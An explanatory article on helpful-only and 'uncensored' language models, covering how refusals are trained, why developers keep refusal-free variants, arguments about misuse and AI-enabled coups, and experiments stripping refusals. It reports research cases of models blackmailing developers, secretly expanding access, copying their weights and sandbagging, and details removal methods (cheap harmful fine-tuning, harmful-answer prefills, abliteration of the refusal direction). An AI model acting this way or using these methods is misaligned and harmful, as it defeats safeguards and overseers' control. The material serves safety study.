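# Helpful-only and constraint-stripped AI models: the risks they add and what they show about built-in constraints

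## What these models are and why they exist

A helpful-only model is an AI language model whose developer trained it to do what users ask, even when the request is harmful. A constraint-stripped model refused such requests until someone trained it further or edited its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. By contrast, companies train the assistants they ordinarily release to be helpful, honest and harmless ("HHH models"). Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep helpful-only models mostly in-house, for testing and research. Constraint-stripped models are mostly public, because people make them from open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Thousands now circulate under the label "uncensored". Both kinds of model raise the questions of how much risk they add and what removing refusals reveals about the constraints that developers train into a model.

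### How a model learns to refuse

Every assistant starts as a base model, a network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic used 400 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), mostly from web pages and books. A base model continues text but holds a conversation poorly. When the researchers had people rate their models in dialogue, they left out the base models because those would probably not have kept to the format.

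A second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out in detail. Paid workers chat with a model, see two responses at each turn and pick one. A separate preference model learns to predict their choices by giving each response a score r, such that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B is

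P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If response A scores one point higher than response B, people prefer A about 73% of the time. The assistant then writes responses to a large set of prompts, each response's score serves as its reward, and training adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring responses more likely. The researchers also subtracted a small penalty from the reward for drifting from the starting model, though they suspected it was unnecessary.

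Harm enters training through the comparisons rather than that formula. Bai and colleagues collected the comparisons in two separate batches. For helpfulness, workers asked for help with ordinary text tasks and picked the more helpful answer. For harmlessness, workers tried to provoke the model, for instance into helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful answer so that training could steer away from it. A preference model trained mainly on one batch did much worse than chance on the other. Training on both batches gives a helpful and harmless assistant, while leaving out the harmlessness batch gives a helpful-only one.

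Under this scheme a refusal is just a response that scores well. Bai and colleagues thought that "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good score on the provocative prompts. The model only has to learn to tell harmful requests from others, which they expected to be easier than learning to be useful. Some of their early versions over-applied this training and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training centred on refusals as brittle when the wording of a request obscures what the user wants. For GPT-5 the company instead trained for "safe-completions", answers that help as far as its safety policy allows. A constraint can therefore take the form of a partial answer as well as a refusal.

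The same weights in a model can produce a recipe or a refusal; no separate component inspects requests and blocks them. Harmlessness training changes which response is likely, but it is not meant to erase what the model learned in pretraining. Bai and colleagues left open whether this kind of training teaches new skills or only concentrates the model on some of the behaviours it already had.

Models can also be cautious without being trained to be. Askell and colleagues steered their models with a prompt of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. The assistant never declined a dangerous request in these conversations, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour, so a developer who wants full compliance may have to train for it.

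### Built-in constraints and external safeguards

A built-in constraint is a disposition in the model's weights to decline or avoid harmful acts. An external safeguard is outside the weights and can be a classifier (a second model that screens exchanges and blocks harmful ones), monitoring, or a limit on who gets access.

Suppose a user asks Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, for working code to break into a hospital's servers. According to Anthropic's system card for the model (the safety report a developer publishes with a release), classifiers screen requests for cybersecurity topics. If one triggers in the app, the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. A software developer using the programming interface gets, by default, a block and a stated reason. These safeguards are external to Fable 5. If the classifiers miss the request,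 Fable 5 has to respond to it, and any refusal then comes from the model's built-in constraint.

Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5 but runs without the added classifiers, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted partners who defend critical software. No classifier would screen the hospital request, so the response would depend on the model's trained dispositions. Anthropic relies on its choice of customers as the external safeguard instead. A helpful-only model, which lacks those dispositions, would look quite safe behind a working classifier but would probably write the code without one.

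The distinction matters most once weights leave the developer's servers, because the developer's classifiers and monitoring don't go with them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, or steals a closed one, gets a model whose only safeguards are its built-in constraints.

### Four conditions that reports confuse

A model may answer harmful requests, or seem ready to, for four different reasons.

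| Condition | What is missing | Who typically holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained to refuse | Harmlessness training, from the start | Developers, for testing and research; makers of some community releases |
| Retrained to comply | Refusals that the model once had, which further training has overwritten | Researchers, and anyone able to retrain an open-weight model |
| Edited to stop refusing | The internal pattern on which refusing depends | Hobbyists and researchers working on open-weight models |
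| Ordinary model, safeguards off | Classifiers, monitoring or other outside protections; the trained refusals remain | The developer, its outside testers, sometimes vetted customers |

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a clear example of a model that never learned to refuse. To make a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, OpenAI's researchers filtered safety-related questions and refusals out of the post-training data, then trained the model against a reward model to answer every query. The second step directly rewarded compliance, in addition to the removal of safety data.

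Retraining to comply, also called anti-refusal training, takes a finished assistant and trains it further on examples of compliance with harmful requests. Editing avoids ordinary retraining and instead targets the refusal direction, a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies refusing and on which refusing largely depends. Hobbyists call suppressing this pattern in the weights "abliteration". An ordinary model with its classifiers off has been neither retrained to comply nor edited. Tests of such a model are one kind of reduced-safeguard run, a term that also covers tests in which the model's refusals have been reduced.

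These differences determine what a given model can be evidence for. Testing a model that never had refusals can show what refusals would have hidden, but finding out how easily refusals can be removed requires a model that had them and lost them. An incident involving an ordinary model with its classifiers turned off may reveal a good deal about that model's training, but nothing about helpful-only models.

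Developers' wording does not always make clear which condition a model is in. In February 2026, Anthropic defined the helpful-only snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 (copies of the model from various points in training) as those "where safeguards and other harmlessness training were removed", which could mean that the company left the training out or that it undid it. In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described a "helpful only" version as one without any safeguards. By June, Anthropic was using "without safeguards" for Mythos 5, the configuration that vetted partners use, which had gone through the company's full post-training. A reader who assumes the phrase meant the same thing in June as in April will wrongly conclude that Anthropic gives customers helpful-only models.

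### From research baseline to public download

The terms "helpful, honest and harmless" (HHH) go back to Askell and colleagues, who used them to define an aligned AI. Being harmless included politely refusing requests for help with dangerous acts, such as building a bomb. They also recognized that helping the user can conflict with avoiding harm to others, which is what makes a helpful-only model possible. Their own assistant got its character mainly from a prompt, and models trained to be only helpful came four months later.

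Bai and colleagues trained helpful-only models to compare them with models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. People who played the attacker got harmful output from the helpful-only models far more easily, while the models trained on both were still very helpful and much less harmful. The researchers noted that OpenAI's InstructGPT, an earlier effort to make GPT-3 more helpful, had no harmlessness training either. Their work added a controlled comparison between models with and without it. In December 2022, a follow-up paper from Anthropic, *Constitutional AI*, also used helpful-only models as a starting point, with the stated aim of training harmless assistants from purely helpful ones.

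The public models came in 2023, for other reasons. Eric Hartford, an independent developer, released uncensored versions of WizardLM, an open chat model, in sizes from 7 to 30 billion parameters, and one of a related model, Wizard-Vicuna. He was early but not the first, since he adapted existing work on another open model, Vicuna. He explained his reasons in an undated blog post, *Uncensored Models*, which links to an article of 8 May 2023.

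According to Hartford, open models of that time refused some requests because their makers had trained them on ChatGPT's answers, which included refusals. The models learned from these when to refuse and how to word it. He quotes a puzzle from the WizardLM training data that asks for the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" to be hidden in a list of quotations about success. The answer in the data is a refusal, on the ground that an AI assistant cannot help with espionage.

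Hartford, who publishes as QuixiAI, released WizardLM models trained on data from which answers of this kind had been removed. According to its page, *WizardLM 13B Uncensored* was intended to have no built-in alignment, so that others could add any sort they wanted. In the table's terms, these models never learned to refuse. "Uncensored" describes the result, whatever the method, so an uncensored model may never have had a constraint to strip.

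Hartford gave four reasons for making them:

- American popular culture is not the only one. He thought ChatGPT's alignment reflected it, with a liberal and progressive slant, and that every group should be able to have its own model.
- Alignment gets in the way of legitimate work. Novels contain murderers, adults write erotic roleplay, and curiosity about how a bomb works is a different thing from building one.
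- The computer is his. A model that runs on his own machine should answer him, as his toaster toasts when he wants.
- Anyone who wants to build a different alignment needs an unaligned model to build it on.

Hartford did not object to alignment as such, and he called it "unarguably a good thing" for popular public services to resist dangerous questions. His last reason is also close to Anthropic's practice in *Constitutional AI*, which started from a model without harmlessness training. But Anthropic then added that training, whereas nothing obliges a person who downloads an uncensored model to do so. Hartford's argument from ownership is harder to dismiss when a user wants help with a word puzzle than with a weapon. On weapons, he answered that users are responsible for what they do with a model's output, as they are with a knife or a car.

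### Why developers keep them

A company testing whether its model could help someone make a weapon learns little if the model refuses to answer. This is the main reason helpful-only versions appear in Anthropic's 2026 system cards. For Claude Opus 4.6, the company tested several helpful-only snapshots alongside several helpful, honest and harmless (HHH) ones and the release candidate, and its final assessment took all their scores into account. In July, the fully trained Claude Opus 5 refused to run a harmful influence campaign, so Anthropic used the helpful-only version to measure how well it could run one, and judged it far from able to do so on its own. Under its compliance framework, the company also gives outside evaluators versions without harmlessness training.

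This method has a weakness because a helpful-only snapshot differs somewhat from the model that ships, and its score can differ for reasons other than refusals. Anthropic found that some Opus 4.6 snapshots did better on weapons-related tests and others on hacking or autonomy. Using the highest score guards against underestimating the model's abilities but doesn't explain why the scores differ. A model might also hold back without openly refusing, which researchers call sandbagging. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's description of a check for this. Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade 1,000 transcripts drawn from its dangerous-capability tests for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness. Some of the transcripts came from a helpful-only snapshot.

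These models are also used for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its failures. A model that answers most attacks gives developers many more failures to study than one that refuses them, and they can use those failures to train the next model or a classifier. Bai and colleagues had their workers pick the more harmful of two responses largely for this reason, so that they could fully explore their models' vulnerabilities. This later caused a problem, because the data was full of things a model should not do and had no examples of a really good reply to a harmful request, one that explains the problem or talks the person out of it. They recommended that others collect the best responses instead.

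Helpful-only models also serve as controls in research on training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI's team studied emergent misalignment, which is broad bad conduct that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example. The team suspected that earlier safety training might make it more or less likely, so they used a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which had no safety training, as a control.

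## Arguments that the models add risk, and arguments that they add little

Models that don't refuse requests could cause harm in four ways, and researchers disagree about how much danger they add. Outsiders could misuse a public model, insiders could misuse a private one, someone could steal or leak a private one, or a model could do something harmful that nobody asked for. People who think the added danger is small mostly respond to the concern about outsiders misusing public models.

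### Four routes to harm

The argument about outsiders has four premises: the model can help with something harmful; its refusals kept some people from getting that help; some of the people who can now get it intend harm; and nothing else available to them would work as well. If all four are true, removing the refusals causes harm that would not otherwise have happened.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, explain why a developer can do little about such misuse once the weights are public. The developer cannot recall existing copies, and malicious users can ignore a licence that forbids misuse. In their clearest example, which involves image generators rather than language models, people trained open models further to produce sexual images of particular individuals. Once someone had shared such a model, non-experts could use it much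 more easily than Photoshop. Many prominent image models run on a phone or laptop.

Insiders are far fewer than outsiders, but they have access to stronger models, because companies use their newest systems internally for weeks or months before releasing them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic used internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. An employee or contractor with a helpful-only version of such a model has capabilities that the public lacks and meets no refusals. The paper says that helpful-only variants substantially increase the potential for misuse, and it assesses the danger from insiders by means, motive and opportunity. A helpful-only model supplies the means, so the company has to rely on vetting its staff, limiting their access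 and monitoring what they do.

The gravest version of the insider argument concerns the people at the top of a company or a government. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. As it bears on models that never refuse, their reasoning is roughly this:

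1. Holding or seizing power takes the cooperation of many people. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers.
2. Some of these people refuse illegal or unethical orders, and their reluctance has been a crucial check on power.
3. AI systems that surpass the best human experts could replace them in planning, weapons design, hacking and eventually fighting.
4. Leaders could have these systems built to obey them, and such systems would not object.
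5. Only a few people may control the most capable systems.

A leader in that position could attempt a coup without persuading anyone to support it. The argument concerns AI far more capable than any that existed when Forethought published it in April 2025. The army would not need to be fully automated, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

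One argument that helpful-only models add risk concerns who can use them. Forethought noted that employees of AI companies had access to such models, and expected that access to narrow as the models became more dangerous. Chief executives might avoid the restrictions by demanding unmonitored use for the sake of productivity. Narrower access makes theft and ordinary misuse less likely, but it could leave one person with abilities that nobody else has. Forethought therefore recommends that several independent parties share access to dangerous capabilities. For models without guardrails, it suggests logging all use, requiring more than one person's permission, or not training them at all. Not training them would conflict with developers' use of helpful-only models for testing. It would also be hard to enforce, since technical staff often fine-tune models in their research and could produce a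 helpful-only model that way.

Most of the power-seizure argument would still apply if helpful-only models disappeared. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company trains an AI engineer to follow any legal instruction, and the AI carries out unethical but legal orders that later make a coup possible. A model could refuse to explain how to build a bomb and still obey a president who had cancelled an election. The model would need a specific constraint against helping anyone seize power, and that constraint would help only if the leader could not have it trained away.

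If an internal variant were stolen or leaked, outsiders could use it without the supervision that insiders are under. Forethought thinks that attempts to steal weights may increase as models improve. But a thief could also steal an ordinary model and train its refusals away, as Delaney and colleagues point out. They judge that stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing the weights of one already in public use, and may be harder. A helpful-only copy would therefore spare the thief only the time, skill and possible loss of quality involved in removing an ordinary model's constraints. That advantage is small if constraints are easy to remove, but it would become large if developers learned to make them durable. Keeping a helpful-only version would then be riskiest for the companies whose constraints are hardest to remove.

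A model can act harmfully without a malicious person directing it. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) compares this to an employee abusing authorized access. In its examples, which come from research settings, models have blackmailed developers or the organizations using them, and have secretly expanded their own access to systems. Delaney and colleagues also list among the dangers models sabotaging AI research and copying their own weights without authorization.

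These examples do not specifically concern helpful-only models. Applying them to such models requires assuming that training a model to decline harmful requests also restrains what it does on its own, so that leaving out this training weakens the restraint. A model trained purely to comply might instead be less likely to pursue anything its user did not ask for. Only experiments on models without refusals can show which is right.

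A power grab could also end in a takeover by the AI. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI to carry it out and could not easily use people to control it, so a misaligned system could very easily take power for itself. Forethought also considers it possible that the plotters would succeed for a while and then lose control to the AI.

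### Why the added risk may be small

Kapoor and colleagues object to treating everything harmful that people could do with a model as risk the model creates. They count only marginal risk, the amount by which open models increase harm beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology such as web search. To estimate it, they ask analysts to take six steps:

- name the attack, the likely attackers and their resources;
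- describe how much of this harm already happens without open models;
- describe the existing defences;
- give evidence that open models add to the harm;
- consider how easily defences could adapt;
- state the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. That did not make the studies wrong, they said, but the studies could not on their own show that open models had increased the risk. Biology was one example. A language model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can the internet, and a lack of information may not be what stops most attackers. (Later tests have measured directly how much help models give.)

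Using the same method, Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk to be considerable for fabricated sexual images and low for the automated discovery of software flaws. They made the judgment about software in February 2024, when they knew of no malicious user who had succeeded at this with an open model. They also assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools. Delaney and colleagues report that by April 2026 Anthropic was keeping Mythos Preview from general release because it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws on its own. Mythos Preview is a closed model, so it does not refute the 2024 judgment about open models, but its abilities make that judgment a poor guide to the risk that a stripped model of similar ability would add.

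The standard is still in use. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a model adds minimal risk if it only copies abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. The paper also notes that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically, and that a comparison on release day cannot determine how much harm will follow, partly because later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections. Delaney and colleagues apply the standard to developers' internal use of models. In their view, a developer has to show only that internal use is not meaningfully riskier than the AI systems and other tools the public already has, not that it carries no risk.

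How much risk a model appears to add depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose ten models are released in turn, and each raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point over the one before. Each release appears to add little risk compared with its predecessor, but together they raise the attacker's chance by ten points. Kapoor and colleagues allow baselines other than the present state of the world, including hypothetical ones, so their method can capture the total increase if the analyst chooses a suitable baseline.

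Refusals may also protect less than they seem to. Determined users can often persuade a model to answer despite its safeguards, and in those cases a model without refusals saves them effort but gives them little new. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are inherently safer, because their safeguards can fail. In April 2025, Forethought also considered the guardrails of the time too easy to get around.

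This argument works less well for people who give up after a few refusals, or who fear that a company will notice their attempts and close their account. It also depends on how good the safeguards are at a given time, since each improvement in them makes a stripped model more useful to an attacker by comparison. A developer therefore cannot consistently claim both that its own models' refusals prevent a great deal of misuse and that equally capable models without refusals add almost no risk.

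Security workers argue that defenders need models that do not refuse. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, an undated brief based on a TechCrunch report, describes a company that sells access to open-weight models with their refusals removed, including a version of GLM-5.3. The company markets them for offensive security operations, red-teaming and testing AI agents. A co-founder, identified only as Devon, says the aim is for defenders to "move as fast as possible" by modelling what bad actors do.

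The argument is strong in computer security, because people look for software flaws both to repair them and to exploit them. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a developer cannot easily tell legitimate from malicious use. A model that refuses most attackers is likely to refuse many defenders too.

Andrew Yoon, whom SC Media describes as an AI safety expert, compares such models to "sociopaths" and predicts that people will use them to do harm. Abliteration.ai lets customers set their own limits through a moderation layer, but at the time of the brief it had no robust identity checks, so it could not reliably keep attackers out. Security firms are divided, and some prefer to fine-tune existing models. Defenders' needs justify giving these models to defenders, which requires a way to identify them. Anthropic attempts this by vetting customers for Mythos 5, a model that keeps its trained refusals,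 though vetting probably favours large organizations over small ones.

The case for letting users set their own limits does not depend on security work. Hartford based his argument on the user's ownership of the computer. Kapoor and colleagues are more concerned with the power of closed-model developers, who alone decide what counts as acceptable behaviour. Those decisions matter more as people get more of their information through such models, and open weights let others decide differently. Kapoor and colleagues also mention researchers who needed a model without safety filters to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech. Most closed models would have suppressed the output they were studying.

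Users have the strongest claim to set a model's limits when they bear the consequences themselves, or when the dispute is about taste or politics. Their claim is weaker when someone else is harmed, such as a woman who had no say in the settings but whose face appears in a fabricated sexual image. In a coup, the user setting the limits would be the coup's leader. Forethought wants models to refuse to help with a coup, but it shares some of the concern about concentrated control and wants most capabilities spread widely so that no single actor gains an overwhelming advantage.

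### Added harm as a formula

Many of these disagreements are about quantities. For one kind of misuse over a fixed period, a rough expression is

added harm = N × a × (p1 − p0) × h

Here N is the number of people with access to the stripped model, and a is the share of them who attempt the harm. An attempt succeeds with probability p1 if the person uses the stripped model and p0 if they use the best alternative. Each success causes harm h on average. Kapoor and colleagues give no formula, but the difference p1 − p0 expresses their central idea.

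Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people have a stripped model and 1 in 1,000 of them attempts a harmful act, for a total of 10 attempts. If 5% of attempts succeed with the model and 4% succeed with the best alternative, the expected number of successes is 0.5 with the model and 0.4 without it. The model therefore adds 0.1 expected successes, and its added harm is 0.1 × h. Attributing all of its users' successes to the model would overstate its contribution fivefold.

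Each argument disputes a different part of the expression.

| Argument | Term | Claim about the term |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can misuse public models | N, p1 | Free downloads reach many people, and the model makes their attempts more likely to succeed |
| Insiders can misuse private models | p1 − p0 | Few people have access, but their models are well ahead of any alternative |
| A leader could seize power | h | A single success could be catastrophic and last indefinitely |
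| Someone could steal or leak an internal variant | N | A model meant for a few people could reach many |
| Only risk beyond the alternatives counts | p0 | Existing tools already give attackers much of their chance of success |
| Users can talk guarded models round | p0 | A guarded model is itself nearly as good as a stripped one |
| Defenders need models that don't refuse | p1, p0, h | Better defences make all attacks less likely to succeed and less damaging |
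| Users should set their own limits | a | Nearly all users mean no harm, and the formula leaves out what they gain |
| The model could act harmfully unasked | None | The harm does not come from anyone's attempt |

The added risk is very sensitive to small changes in p0. If better safeguards and fewer alternatives cut p0 from 4% to 1% in the example, the same stripped model adds 0.4 successes instead of 0.1. A small group can also matter. Suppose that 100 insiders include the same share of attackers as the outsiders, and that a far stronger model raises their chance of success from 4% with public tools to 20%. The expected number of extra successes is 0.016, about a sixth of the outsiders' 0.1. The insiders add more harm than the outsiders if each insider success does more than about six times as much damage as an outsider success.

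The expression assumes that the same people would attempt the harm with or without the stripped model. Some people might try only because they have a model that runs privately and never refuses. If only 5 of the 10 attackers in the first example would have tried without the model, it raises the expected number of successes by 0.3, from 0.2 to 0.5. Uplift studies, which compare how well people do with and without a model, would miss this effect because the researchers tell both groups to try.

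For a seizure of power, the terms also depend on one another. Giving more people access raises N, but Forethought argues that a small group would find it harder to take over a country if its rivals had the same capabilities, so wider access might lower p1. And h is so large that even a tiny p1 − p0 gives an enormous result. Nobody can measure that difference, so the formula cannot show how serious the danger is.

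### Harm that nobody attempts

The formula misses all harm that a model does unasked. Suppose a company has a stripped model reorganize its files overnight, and the model deletes the backups to finish sooner. Nobody attempted any harm, so *a* is zero and the formula gives zero added harm, however much the company lost.

An estimate of this danger would start with the number of tasks people give the model and how often it does something harmful during one, compared with an ordinary model on the same tasks. If people run a million tasks and the rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000 (again, invented numbers), there are 10 extra harmful acts, even if no user has bad intentions. Kapoor and colleagues excluded such cases by restricting their analysis to intentional misuse. They also left aside scenarios in which AI takes over, and acknowledged that their framework cannot account for dangers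 no one has yet thought of.

The two kinds of danger also call for different precautions. Vetting users lowers the share who attempt harm, but it doesn't change how often a model misbehaves while working for honest users. Delaney and colleagues therefore ask companies to assess the model separately from the staff, for instance by giving it chances to act against its developer when it appears to be unmonitored. They expect that safety claims based on what a model cannot do will weaken as models improve, and that evidence about its inclinations will probably matter most in the long run. For a helpful-only model, that evidence has to come from testing that model itself, because the released assistant was trained differently and may have different inclinations.

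## Experiments that remove refusals from a model

Refusals protect against the misuse of a stolen or downloaded model only if they are hard to remove. Experiments in 2023 and 2024 found that removing them from the models of the time was quick and cheap, and did little damage to the models' other abilities. Work from 2025 and 2026 on what remains after removal casts doubt on the idea that these models had no values, only a habit of refusing.

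### A little further training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat, both of which initially refused nearly all harmful requests. They trained each model a little further on examples of compliance, then gave it 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibited. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5 for harm, and the researchers calculated the share that got a 5. They kept the test instructions separate from the training examples, so a model could not get a high score by repeating those examples.

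| Further training | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| A public collection of ordinary requests and answers | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |

The models already had the knowledge to do the 330 harmful things, since ten examples could not have taught it to them. The examples made the models generally comply with harmful requests. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten examples cost less than 20 cents, while developers had used thousands or millions of examples to make such models safe. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training had changed the models only superficially.

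GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights never left OpenAI. The researchers used a service that lets customers train their own version of the model. Keeping weights secret therefore doesn't protect a model's refusals if customers can have the weights changed. The researchers told OpenAI about the results before publishing.

The last row of the table covers training done without harmful intent. The data had nothing to do with dangerous requests, yet both models became noticeably more willing to answer them. A second set of ordinary data had a similar but smaller effect. The researchers suggest that a model may lose some of its safety training as it learns something else, or that training it to be helpful conflicts with keeping it harmless. Refusals weakened unevenly, and requests about malware and fraud were among those the models answered more often. A company that adapts a model to tutor schoolchildren could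 weaken the model's refusals without noticing.

These models are old, and OpenAI may have changed its service since, but the experiment showed that developers can't assume refusals will survive further training, even training that looks harmless.

### The first few words of an answer

Qi and another group of colleagues later proposed an explanation for why so little training was enough. In Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, the argument starts from how a model writes. It produces one token at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the text so far. The probability of a whole answer to a request x is the product of these steps:

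P(answer) = P(token 1 | x) × P(token 2 | x, token 1) × P(token 3 | x, tokens 1 and 2) × …

Training can therefore make a harmful answer very unlikely by changing only the first factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model opens its answer to a dangerous request with "Sure" half the time, and that safety training cuts this to once in a thousand. Every harmful answer that opens with "Sure" becomes 500 times less likely, but if "Sure" does appear, the model continues exactly as the base model would have.

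To test whether real models had learned this shortcut, the researchers paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers written by another model. They gave the same text to a safety-trained model and to the base model it came from, then compared the two models' predictions of what would come next at each position in the answer. Because neither model was generating its own answer, an early refusal could not hide the trained model's later predictions.

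The measure they used is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions agree and grows as they move apart. If p(w) is the probability that the trained model gives to token w, and q(w) is the base model's, then

D = Σ p(w) × ln(p(w) / q(w)),

with the sum taken over every possible token. Suppose that only two tokens are possible at the start of an answer, one that begins a refusal and one that begins compliance. If the trained model gives them 99% and 1%, and the base model gives them 20% and 80%, D is about 1.5. If the two models' predictions further on are 60/40 and 55/45, D is about 0.005. Safety training has changed the first choice a great deal and the later one hardly at all.

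Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B both followed this pattern. The difference between trained and base models was far larger over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later on. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment, and two further tests support it:

- They made base models begin their answers with a stock refusal. With the most effective wording, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The models had learned from ordinary text what usually follows "I apologize, but I cannot".
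- They made the safety-trained Llama-2 begin with the opening of a harmful answer. After five tokens of it, 42.1% of the completed answers were harmful, and after 40 tokens 57.0% were.

Training may produce this pattern because it doesn't require the model to learn anything deeper. People who write example answers don't write refusals that start halfway through bomb instructions. Reinforcement learning scores what the model writes, so once a model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never writes the harmful continuation that a low score would discourage.

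The same measurement explains why retraining works so fast. When the team trained Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens. To test whether this change was the cause, the researchers repeated the training while keeping the predictions for those tokens close to the original model's. Only 4.6% of answers were then harmful, compared with 88.9% without the restriction. This is stronger evidence than the measurement alone, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the effect mostly disappeared.

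*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) repeats the position-by-position measurement and finds that, between tokens 20 and 100, training in stages suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did. Shallowness therefore seems to come from particular training methods rather than from a limit on all safety training.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examines a model's internal activity instead of its next word. The longer a harmful answer gets, the more clearly this activity differs from the activity during a harmless answer. The difference is clearest when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and much fainter in the words of the answer. A model's internal activity can apparently indicate that an answer is harmful even as the model continues writing it.

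### One direction inside the model

As a model processes a request, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers. A direction is a fixed pattern across such a list, and each list can match the pattern strongly or weakly. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that each of 13 open chat models had a direction that controlled refusal. The models came from five families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters.

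When the researchers suppressed the direction, the models stopped refusing most of a set of 100 harmful instructions. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. These results show that the direction is necessary for refusal, and that adding it is enough to produce a refusal even when the request gives no reason for one.

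They also made the suppression permanent by editing the weights, a method called abliteration. The compliance rates below are for 159 harmful requests from a standard test. "Standing instructions" are the text a developer places before every conversation, and the unedited models had them too.

| Model | Unedited | Edited, with standing instructions | Edited, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
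| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

In the single-direction paper, the edited 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model complied with fewer than one request in twenty when given its usual instructions. Those instructions include explicit safety guidelines, while Qwen's are minimal, but the researchers' further analysis suggested that the wording did not explain the whole difference between the two models. So something in Llama-2 could still hold back harmful answers after the edit. This offers little protection in practice, because anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the instructions out.

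The edit had little effect on ordinary ability. On tests of general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics, the largest model in each family scored within 1.5 percentage points of its original score, and sometimes above it. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, where scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions cover conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

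Newer results suggest that the edit has more side effects than this. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, suppressed the same kind of direction in seven models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and found TruthfulQA losses of 3.0 to 8.3 points. When they used a more careful method to find the directions, the losses were about 40% smaller on average, so part of the damage comes from imprecise editing rather than the absence of refusals. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested for side effects with 21,600 decisions under uncertainty and found that the edit also changed choices unrelated to harmful requests. The edit can therefore change a model in ways that benchmarks don't measure, even if its benchmark scores stay the same.

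### Several directions, and a common core

Arditi and colleagues described their result as an existence proof that each model had at least one such direction. They did not claim to have found the best one or to know what it represented, and suggested that it might be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues found that more than one direction controls refusal. In every model they tested, they identified groups of up to five directions such that any mixture of them, in positive amounts, also controlled refusal. They then looked for independent directions, meaning that suppressing one left the model's expression of the other unchanged. Several pairs and larger sets met this standard. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, suppressing several independent directions together removed more refusals than suppressing any one of them, as one would expect if they affected refusal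 in different ways. However, the researchers used the same target answers to search for all the directions, so some may be less distinct than they look, and the search may have missed others.

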